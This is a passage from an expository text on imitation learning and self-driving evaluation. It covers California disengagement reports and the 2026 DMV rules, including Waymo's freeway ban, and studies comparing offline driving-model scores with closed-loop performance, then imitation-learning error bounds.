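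Disengagements do not measure per-action accuracy. A self-driving car adjusts its steering and speed many times a second, and the reports do not include how many of these decisions it made or how many were wrong. One takeover may follow a single bad decision or several seconds of bad ones. The data therefore cannot be used to calculate ε or test a formula like T²ε, and they are only indirect evidence of whether per-action scores predict safe runs. They are relevant because regulators tried to judge policies by failures on the road and ran into a different set of problems.

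### The first million miles

Banerjee and colleagues analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. Many were scanned documents, and their formats varied by company, so the team converted them to text. They then used keywords to sort the descriptions by type of fault. The data covered 144 vehicles, which drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

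Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives an average of 210 miles per disengagement. The study's average is 262 because it aggregates by car and by manufacturer. Neither average is representative of any company. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove 95% of the miles and averaged about 2,300 miles per disengagement, while the other companies together averaged about 12. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz reported 64% of the disengagements from 0.4% of the miles, and Bosch described all of its disengagements as planned tests.

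Disengagements were also more dangerous at some companies than at others. Waymo had one accident for about every 18 disengagements, while Delphi had one in 572. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz together had none in 3,427. At Waymo's rate, they would have had about 185 accidents.

Perception problems, such as failing to detect a traffic light, lane marking, construction zone or emergency vehicle, caused about 44% of disengagements. Poor decisions about how to move caused about 20%, and faults in the computing system, such as a crashed program or a failed sensor, caused 33.6%. These percentages leave out Tesla, which gave almost no causes, and the breakdown by company has no entries for Bosch, Mercedes-Benz or GM Cruise. The remaining four companies reported 1,431 disengagements, about 27% of the total, so the percentages may not hold for the other companies.

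Banerjee and colleagues also examined how a fault in one part of a car spreads to others. In their model, a recognition system identifies objects from sensor data. A planner uses those results to choose a movement, and another component turns the plan into commands for the steering and brakes. If the recognition system misses an object or detects it late, the planner can choose a bad movement even though the planner is working as designed.

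Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with an accident in Mountain View. A pedestrian started to cross at a junction, and a Waymo prototype decided to yield but did not stop. The test driver took control as a precaution. With a car in front and another changing lanes behind, the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the prototype. The other driver was legally at fault, but Banerjee and colleagues give the prototype a significant share of the responsibility because its perception system did not keep up with the changing scene and its planner then made poor decisions.

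The fault in this case passed between components, whereas in the T²ε derivation a wrong action at one step changes the situation at the next. But the delay also used up time, so the human had worse options when they took over. In the terms of DAgger's guarantee, the error had poor recoverability, because an attentive expert took control before the collision and still could not prevent it. Test drivers took an average of 0.85 seconds to assume control after an alert, not including the time needed to notice a problem the car has not detected.

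Annual totals also don't show how failures are spread over time. Banerjee and colleagues recommended that the DMV collect the miles between disengagements for each vehicle. Such records could have shown whether a car's hazard rate was roughly constant or its failures came in bunches. This difference matters as much for cars as for the two filing assistants with the same 1% error rate.

### From misread frames to takeovers

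*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to connecting takeovers with a frame-by-frame score. It reports a road test by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, who used a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. They made 26 trips on a fixed suburban route over four days in September 2025, six of them without a disengagement. In total, the van drove 236 km in automated mode and had 30 disengagements, about one every 8 km.

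An annotator then reviewed the recordings and judged the cause and severity of each takeover. Perception failures caused 12 takeovers, planning failures eight, hardware faults three, and an error in the van's estimated position one. The other six happened because the safety driver was too cautious. In eight of the perception failures, the software lost track of an object it had already detected. In one case, it lost track of a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it. In six of the planning failures, the van got stuck waiting behind stationary vehicles because its software could not distinguish parked cars from queued traffic.

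The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. At three of the other four, the software classified a red light as green or off, and at the fourth it failed to detect a green light. Seegert and colleagues did not measure the error rate per camera frame, but they estimate that it was below 1%, since a few wrong frames in a row were enough to cause a failure. The full route had 13 traffic lights, so at the observed failure rate, about 15% of full trips would need at least one takeover at a light.

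No one could have predicted this from a frame score alone. If the software misreads 1% of frames, the errors are independent, and three in a row cause a failure, then the chance of three errors starting at any given frame is one in a million. Over an approach of 200 frames, that is about one in 5,000. The van failed at one light in 79. Its errors were probably clustered, because whatever makes one frame hard to read is usually still there in the next. The numbers in this example are invented, but with any similar numbers, a short run of consecutive errors would still do more harm than the same number scattered over the whole drive.

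The study is small, and a research van on one route does not represent commercial cars. Its frame errors are also perception errors, and perception is only one part of choosing an action. But the study gives reasons for individual takeovers in more detail than the California reports do.

### The last reports

The final set of California reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in those 12 months, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). That was about double the 4,498,066 miles in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Of the 9 million miles, 4.192 million were driverless, up from 552,895 the year before, according to a California State Assembly paper.

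In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes limits on robotaxi companies' liability, compiled figures for three companies from the DMV's data.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

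Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before, with 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles. The averages are correct, but they don't support the group's headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. With an average of 646 miles, many stretches between takeovers could have been longer than 700 miles. If takeovers had come at random and at a constant rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have had none.

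In its announcement, the DMV warns against using these figures to compare companies, because it did not design the reports for that purpose. Such a comparison would make Zoox look three times as good as Waymo, and Waymo thirty times as good as Nuro.

### Why a lower count need not mean a safer car

A company can reduce its disengagements without improving its software, by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene or by testing on quieter roads. A company that tells drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt will report more disengagements, though its testing may be safer. In the early California data, drivers started about half of Waymo's disengagements and the cars started the rest. Seegert and colleagues judged that a fifth of the takeovers in Munich were unnecessary. Five of these unnecessary takeovers happened as the van approached an object it had already detected.

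Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the disengagement count a messy statistic because different teams reported different things. The Robot Report criticized the 2023 figures on similar grounds, because companies reported their own numbers and some tested on much quieter roads than others. Banerjee and colleagues thought that differing views of what counted as "safe" operation or a technology "failure" could lead to underreporting, but they could not estimate how much.

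Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Waymo's average rose from about 2,300 miles per disengagement in the earliest reports to 11,000 by early 2019 and 19,234 in the last ones. Some of that increase very likely came from better software. But a company can change its routes and its instructions to drivers from one year to the next. Nuro's disengagements per mile tripled in a single year, and we can't tell from the totals whether its software got worse, it moved to harder roads, or its drivers became more cautious.

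The count also excluded commercial service, because companies with a deployment permit, which allows them to offer rides to the public, did not have to report disengagements from it. The Assembly's paper identifies Waymo as the only company with such a permit for cars without a human driver, and gives its total from 2023 onwards as 61.5 million miles. That is about 18 times the test mileage in its last annual report. As Waymo's service grew, the official count covered a shrinking share of the driving that passengers and other road users encountered. Even within the test programme, nearly half of the miles in the last year were driven with no test driver on board to take over.

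### What would have happened without the takeover

Once a human takes the wheel, nobody can see what the software would have done. It might have corrected itself, stopped in an awkward place or hit something. Disengagements therefore give some information about the chance of a first error, but they don't show how many later steps that error would have spoiled. Two cars could each have one takeover per 10,000 miles even if one would have recovered within a second every time and the other would have crashed every time.

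Developers try to fill this gap with counterfactual simulation, which estimates what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. An engineer reconstructs the scene from the car's recordings, starts the simulation just before the takeover and lets the driving software keep control. If the simulated car stays safe, the takeover was probably precautionary. If it hits something, the takeover probably prevented a collision, and the simulation gives some idea of how severe it would have been.

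The answer depends on how the simulator controls everyone else on the road. The simplest method is to replay their recorded movements, but after the takeover those people were reacting to the human driver. If the test driver braked and the car behind braked too, the car behind still brakes in the replay, even if the simulated car speeds up. The alternative is to program other road users to react, but then the result depends on how accurately the programmer has modeled people's behavior. Either way, errors in the simulation can build up just as a policy's errors do, so the first few seconds are usually more reliable than what follows.

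Perception failures are harder to reproduce, because a simulator that gives the planner a clean list of nearby objects leaves out the glare or the half-hidden vehicle that caused the original mistake. The company being judged also usually runs the simulation, using software that outsiders cannot inspect.

Seegert and colleagues answered the same question by having a person review the van's logs. They put takeovers in a separate category if the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and suggest adding objective measures, such as the time remaining before a collision. They doubt that any single number would be enough for deadlocks and traffic violations.

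### The 2026 rules

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. The rules ended disengagement reporting because, according to the DMV's statement of reasons, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft had argued that companies were spending effort reporting routine takeovers that had no bearing on safety.

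A company must still report when a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This requirement excludes takeovers made only out of caution and leaves the company to decide what counts as a malfunction. If software steers into a closed lane while every component is running normally, one engineer might call that a system failure and another might call it a poor decision by a working system.

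Other new measures don't depend on a test driver intervening. Companies must report hard braking during tests, driverless cars that become immobilised, collisions, and miles driven in testing and in commercial service. Police can issue a notice to a company when one of its cars commits a traffic violation. A memo from the California DMV (2026) sets out monthly and quarterly reports in place of annual ones.

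The California DMV had published proposed thresholds for hard braking in February. They covered only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking would count as hard if the car lost at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour) and decelerated at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Passengers would certainly notice that deceleration, which is about half the acceleration due to gravity.

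A physical threshold is less open to interpretation than a driver's reasons for taking over, but it can't separate good driving from bad. A car may brake hard because it detected a queue too late, or because it responded correctly to another driver cutting in front of it. If a car fails to brake when it should, the count doesn't include that failure.

Extending some of the reports to commercial service may matter more than the choice of measure. The disengagement reports never covered the service that the public uses, but regulators can now compare the number of immobilised cars in that service with the miles driven.

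### Waymo's freeway ban

The new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways.

Waymo had started offering freeway rides to the public a year earlier. It paused them in May 2026 after several robotaxis drove into sections closed for construction, and began restoring them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). During the pause, the company filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer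 swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

The restriction took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. It covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Before freeway service can resume, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable.

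Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes largely isolated. It also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

Waymo's published crash rates contrast with the DMV's warning. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. Such comparisons depend heavily on which human baseline researchers use. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that self-driving cars in 2014–2016 had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. But their human figure covered only crashes on highways and freeways, while the self-driving companies had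 to report every collision, most of which were minor.

Waymo's crash rates, even if exactly right, are compatible with the DMV's decision. A crash rate is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and freeway construction closures can make up only a small part of those. The cars could handle nearly every closure badly and still have an excellent average. A car that drives into a work zone and gets out without touching anything does not raise the crash rate, although the same mistake could kill a road worker on another night.

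The three cars at Burlingame also show that errors across a fleet are not independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, so a mistake that looks rare in the mileage statistics can occur several times in one place. The old disengagement count would not have included such incidents in commercial service, where companies were exempt and no test driver was on board. Under the new rules, a car that enters a closure without a collision might appear in the data if the police issue a notice, if the car gets stuck, or if the company classes the event as a system failure. In explaining the ban, the DMV cited specific incidents and the fact that they kept happening, but no rate per mile.

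## 2018–2025: Driving models tested on recordings and in simulation

California's road data contained no per-action score to compare with the takeovers. With a driving simulator, researchers can score a model's steering on recorded images, then let the same model drive and count the trips it completes. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found a surprisingly weak connection between smaller steering errors and more completed trips.

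### Steering error and completed trips

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to drive in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. The networks learned by behavioral cloning from an automated expert that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They differed in size, training method and amount of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. Each network chose only the steering angle, and the expert supplied the throttle and brake.

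The offline test measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. In the closed-loop test, each network attempted 25 trips to assigned destinations among other cars and pedestrians. Codevilla and colleagues ran both tests at 11 stages of each network's training. Their main figures cover the half of the models with the better offline scores, driving in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

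The correlation between steering error and success rate had a size of 0.39 when the test used images from one forward camera during expert driving, the usual test at the time. A size of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean the success rate could be calculated exactly from the steering error. At 0.39, steering error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared).

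The correlation improved when the test data included situations away from the expert's normal path. Adding noise to the expert's actions, so that the car strayed and had to correct itself, raised it to 0.54. Using images from two side cameras as well, angled 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly what the forward camera would show if the car were pointing the wrong way, so its images serve the same purpose in testing that ALVINN's shifted images served in training.

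Part of the remaining mismatch comes from noise in the closed-loop test. For a model that succeeds half the time, a success rate measured over 25 trips has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even an ideal offline measure would not correlate perfectly with it.

### Four reasons for the mismatch

The gains from noise and side cameras suggest that distribution shift was a large part of the problem. A model with a low average error can drive badly for three other reasons, which need different remedies.

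- Rare cases: the test includes the difficult situations, but there are so few of them that they barely affect the average.
- Unequal costs: two errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Steering slightly too far left may be harmless on an empty road and cause a crash beside a parked lorry.
- Shortcut learning: the model relies on a cue that predicts the expert's action in recordings but is misleading when the model drives.

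Codevilla and colleagues illustrate the problem of rare cases with 1,816 real dashboard videos. Three existing models had to choose whether to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right.

| Model | All frames | Straight | Stopping | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier frames | 78.0% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| With memory (CNN + LSTM) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 49.3% |
| With memory (FCN + LSTM) | 83.3% | 90.4% | 80.7% | 50.7% |

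The best model was right on 83.3% of frames overall but only 50.7% of frames in turns. The best and worst models were almost equal on straight roads and 18 points apart in turns, yet their overall scores differed by only about 5 points. Most of the difference between the models was therefore in turns, which had little influence on the average. Because these scores are for single frames, they don't mean that a car would miss half its turns.

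The unequal effects of errors are easier to see in two of the simulated models, which had similar prediction errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials. On the recordings, both often departed from the expert's steering, but the model that crashed also made a large, brief error in a turn. That error hardly changed its average but would have been enough to cause a crash. Another two models had the same mean squared error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%.

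### Offline measures that predict driving better

Codevilla and colleagues looked for a measure that would work with ordinary recordings from one camera, and they expected that adding up errors over time would help. Small random steering errors to the left and right tend to cancel out, so the car wobbles around the correct path, but a steady error to one side takes it off the road. They therefore multiplied each signed steering error by the car's speed, added up the results over several consecutive frames, and used the size of the total as a rough estimate of how far the car would drift.

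Neither this nor weighting errors by speed alone improved the correlation. A likely reason is that every recorded frame still comes from the expert's path. Summing the errors means assuming that the model would keep making the same ones as the car drifted. But the view of the road changes as a car drifts, so a model that would steer back can have the same accumulated error as one that would not.

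Simpler changes worked better.

| Offline measure (forward camera, expert driving) | Size of correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 |
| Quantized classification error | 0.65 |

Absolute error doesn't square the differences, so a few large ones affect the result less. Quantized classification error sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts how often the model picks the wrong category. Thresholded relative error counts the frames in which the model's error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's steering angle, so it is strict on straight roads and lenient in sharp turns. Codevilla and colleagues also compared six training choices in two towns. The model with the lowest thresholded error was the best driver in 10 of the 12 comparisons, while the model with the lowest squared error was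 the best driver in 6.

A measure can rank models well but be useless as an error rate. The model that completed 56% of its trips differed from the expert's steering angle by more than the 10% threshold in 93% of frames. On a straight road, the expert's angle is usually close to zero, so even a tiny difference counts as an error. If ε were 93% and any error ruined the trip, as in the formula for independent errors, the model would almost never have completed a trip.

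### Longer routes and a weaker correlation

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the comparison in harder conditions. They used 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, and their models controlled speed as well as steering. They obtained 82 models by varying the network, the sensors and the length of training, and by randomly switching off some of a network's units while it drove.

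In a simple success rate, a car that completes 95% of its route counts as a failure, the same as one that never leaves the start. Aich and colleagues therefore focused on CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions such as collisions and running red lights. They also looked at eight other closed-loop measures.

The best measures from 2018 did worse here. Quantized classification error had a correlation of 0.22 with Driving Score, and thresholded relative error had 0.56, compared with about 0.65 for both in 2018. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 2018 ones are correlations with success rate and cover only the better half of the models. But Aich and colleagues found that standard offline measures also correlated poorly with success rate.

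They suspected that failures happen mostly when a model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the same input through a network several times, switching off different units each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. They then gave errors more weight where the variation was large. This raised the correlation from 0.61, for the best earlier measure, to 0.69. They reported this as a gain of "over 13%", which is a relative improvement, not 13 percentage points. Estimating uncertainty from a group of models instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

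The weights probably work by identifying moments that are difficult for any driving model. When Aich and colleagues used one fixed model's uncertainty to weight every model's errors, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long they had trained the fixed model. This is about as good as using each model's own uncertainty. The method therefore mainly addresses rare cases, by giving more weight to the few frames that matter, but it can't add situations that the recordings lack. It also combines several error measures with tuned weights, and if the researchers tuned them on the same 82 models, the gain may be smaller on new models.

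Aich and colleagues also tested two small real vehicles. One drove short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys. In those tests, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with all five closed-loop measures. The other, a converted radio-controlled car, drove a longer route on an uneven pedestrian plaza, where it had to make five turns and deal with three people crossing. There, the weighted error was the best predictor of success, but unweighted error predicted Driving Score better. The team has yet to test the method on full-sized cars.

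### Good scores without looking at the road

Researchers also compare driving models on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. A model plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and the main score is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network that used no camera or laser data, only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus an instruction to go left, right or straight on. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, a leading camera-based model. The researchers call their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

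The network had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD-Base, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is only two or three of 4,819 test samples. The collision test was also too coarse to measure such a small difference reliably. It divided the scene into squares half a metre wide and wrongly counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data involved driving straight ahead. A rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed had an average error of 0.83 metres, lower than that of two well-known camera-based models when they had no information about the car's own motion. Giving the driving model VAD-Base blank images raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while halving its speed reading instead raised the error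 to 3.19 metres.

They then measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. Paths from a network with no camera input did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD, a camera-based model, although the network's average distance error was lower (0.35 metres against 0.46). UniAD also has an optional step that adjusts its path away from other road users. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

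These weaknesses appeared in tests where no model was driving, so distribution shift can't explain them. They come from too many easy scenes, a score that doesn't account for the road edge, and models that rely on the car's own speed. Researchers can improve all three in an open-loop test, which supports the argument in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) that open-loop testing is still useful with well-chosen data and measures.

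### Shortcuts that work only on recordings

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example of shortcut learning. A model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the model is driving, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the light can't prompt it to brake when a pedestrian steps out. A model trained with the dashboard covered would have to use the view of the road.

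The car's past motion can act in the same way. Human drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier, so a model can score well by continuing the recorded movement. When the model drives, the past movement is its own, so continuing it also continues any mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites driving models that, when given the car's past positions, predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove much worse.

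Recording more expert driving does not solve this, because the cue is just as reliable in the new recordings. The model can also fail in situations that look ordinary. For example, a car that has stayed in its lane may still not brake for a pedestrian.

### Planners that imitate better and drive worse

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found a similar effect of past motion in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They used nuPlan, a simulator that is built from 1,300 hours of real driving and gives planners exact information about the road and nearby traffic. Its offline score compares a planned path with the human driver's path over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers 15 seconds of simulated driving and includes collisions, progress and comfort. When a simple network received the car's past motion as well as its current motion, the network's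 offline score rose from 69 to 72 out of 100, but its closed-loop score fell from 50 to 34.

A comparison of complete planners showed an even larger disagreement.

| Planner | Offline score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (hand-written rules) | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and simulation) | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned addition) | 84 | 93 |

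IDM follows the centre of a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. In one scene, it drove safely but got a low offline score because it chose a different lane from the human. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but in simulation its small errors accumulated because of distribution shift until the car left the road.

The nuPlan benchmark paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic also follows IDM's rules. Any such advantage is probably small, because IDM scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 77 when they followed IDM's rules.

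PDM-Hybrid shows that an offline score can have little to do with how well a car drives. PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of that path and uses a learned network to make the rest more like a human's. The car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the change doubled the offline score without affecting the driving. PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which rewarded both offline scores and driving performance.

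### Short simulations from recorded scenes

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test that uses real camera images but scores a plan by its simulated outcome. The model plans once, and a simulator moves the car along that plan for four seconds while other road users follow their recorded movements. The scene scores zero if the car leaves the road or is at fault for hitting another road user. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, safety margins and comfort. A safe plan can therefore score well even if the human driver drove differently.

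NAVSIM also removes most of the easy scenes. On unfiltered data, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for a human. After filtering, it scored 22% and the human 95%. A network given only the car's motion and a navigation instruction scored 65.6%, below the 83–84% of models with cameras, so this approach, which had worked on nuScenes, was no longer competitive.

These changes deal better with rare cases and with differences in how serious errors are than with distribution shift. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original NAVSIM as open-loop because the model gets no new observation after its first plan. NAVSIM's score matched closed-loop results better than distance-based scores did. The match was closer when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds than when they lasted 15, as one would expect if errors build up over time.

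In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage that starts from places the car might have reached. Before testing, they generated artificial camera images from positions up to two metres to either side of the human's path, and from points further ahead or behind. The model plans again from each position, and positions close to the end of its first plan count most. Because the images are ready in advance, a scene needs about 13 plans instead of the 80 in a full simulation. Across 83 planners, the scores had a correlation of 0.89 with those from an eight-second closed-loop test, compared with 0.83 for a single stage.

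Cao and colleagues also checked whether the artificial images themselves were causing errors. One camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, but 44.2 on artificial images from displaced positions. It identified roads and vehicles almost equally well in both sets of artificial images, so most of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar positions. However, the displaced views also show a later moment, which may be harder to handle. Cao and colleagues have compared their test only with other simulations, and do not claim that it predicts how real cars perform.

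### Comparing designs and scaling one up

A test that works for eight seconds may not predict how a car handles a whole route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, which uses 220 short CARLA routes with traffic that reacts to the car. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For ordinary distance error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven models, which is not statistically significant, but the values they list give about −0.14.

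The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores on NAVSIM and came third overall there, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They suggest that driving slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but on a long route can make a car miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. This explanation is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the models that beat it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the Driving Score used in this comparison leaves out the penalty for slow driving. The cause remains uncertain, because the comparison covers only eight models and scores can vary by about five points between runs.

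*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating such scores as indirect evidence and combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which other traffic reacts.

The strongest evidence in favour of offline scores comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Waymo's researchers trained increasingly large versions of one design. As they used more computing power, both the offline prediction error and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell. A developer scaling up a single design may therefore be able to track progress with the offline score, even though it is a poor way to choose between designs.

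Waymo's method of counting failures probably made the two measures agree more closely. A simulated drive failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The last two conditions measure how closely the model imitates a human, as the offline score does. The overall count doesn't show whether collisions alone fell at the same rate.

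## 2020–2025: When low per-action error is enough

Between 2020 and 2025, theorists worked out conditions under which a policy that rarely makes mistakes on recordings of an expert will also do well over whole runs.

### How many recordings cloning needs

The T²ε limit on the extra cost of a cloned policy takes the error rate ε as given. It doesn't say how many recordings a policy needs to reach that rate, or whether a cleverer method could avoid the T². Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, answered both questions for a very simple kind of task. They assume that:

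- the task has a finite number of situations, written |S|, and what the learner knows about one situation tells it nothing about another;
- the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step;
- each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a bad run of T steps can lose at most T;
- the learner has N recorded runs of the expert.

The expected extra cost of cloning is then at most of order |S|T²/N, ignoring constant factors. (These papers write H for the horizon.)

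The cloned policy copies the expert in every situation that the recordings include, so it errs only in situations that they lack. If the expert meets a situation at a given step with probability p, the situation will be missing from all N recorded runs at that step with probability (1 − p)^N. That situation therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate. This is never more than about 0.37/N, because common situations are nearly always recorded and very rare ones seldom come up. Across all |S| situations, the error rate ε is at most about 0.37|S|/N, so T²ε is at most about 0.37|S|T²/N. To keep the same limit for a task twice as long, the engineer needs four times as many recordings.

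In the worst case, no method does better, even if the learner can act in the task for N runs and ask the expert for the right action at every step, as in DAgger. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with a task that contains a bad state that earns no reward and can't be escaped. A learner that meets an unfamiliar situation has to guess, and a wrong guess can leave it in the bad state for the rest of the run. The expert can't help it there, because no action leads out.

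This is a stronger claim than Ross and Bagnell made in 2010. Their example of quadratic growth assumed that a policy already had an error rate of ε. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, on the same example, a policy cloned from a single recorded run would make no errors.

Knowing exactly how each action changes the situation, for instance from a perfect simulator, does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that splits the recordings in half and copies the expert in every situation found in the first half. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that its runs pass through the remaining situations about as often as the runs in the second half do. For a deterministic expert, this reduces T² to T^1.5, a factor of 10 for a run of 100 steps.

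### Recoverability helps only a learner that sees the recovery

In most tasks, mistakes do less damage than in one with an inescapable bad state. In 2021, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, added the assumption that an expert who takes one wrong action and then resumes normal behaviour loses at most μ in total reward. Here μ is the quantity u from DAgger's guarantee. Under this assumption, a learner that can query the expert falls short of the expert's total reward by an amount of order μ|S|T/N. If μ is 5 and the run has 100 steps, this is a twentieth of |S|T²/N.

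A learner that has only recordings gets no such benefit in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues added a single action that leads out of the bad state, so the expert could recover at once. But the expert never enters that state, so the recordings never show it. The learner has to find the one useful action among at least T possibilities, which is much the same position Mario was in when stuck against an obstacle.

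Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, object that recoverability requires every wrong action to do little damage, which often isn't true of tasks with serious risks. In their method, the expert takes over only when the learner's action would cause a loss greater than a threshold p. If this happens in a share d of situations, the extra loss is at most pT + dεT². With T = 100, ε = 0.1%, p = 0.005 and d = 5%, the limit equals one bad step, compared with 10 for cloning. But the expert has to know how much loss each action would cause, and a human supervisor can often only guess.

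### Training on the probability of whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which cloning from recordings does not depend on the horizon. They studied policies that assign a probability to each possible action and are trained with *logarithmic loss*, or log loss. The loss for one recorded action is −ln q, where q is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. This loss is near zero when q is near 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

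The sum of these losses over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all of the expert's actions. For example, a policy that gives each of 100 expert actions a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 per action and 1.0 for the run, so it would reproduce the whole sequence with probability 37%.

The theory compares a policy with the expert using the squared *Hellinger distance* between their runs. This is the sum, over all possible runs, of the squared difference between the square root of the run's probability under the expert and the square root of its probability under the policy. It is 0 if the policy produces the same mix of runs as the expert, and 2 if they have no runs in common.

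This argument applies to a deterministic expert. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs.

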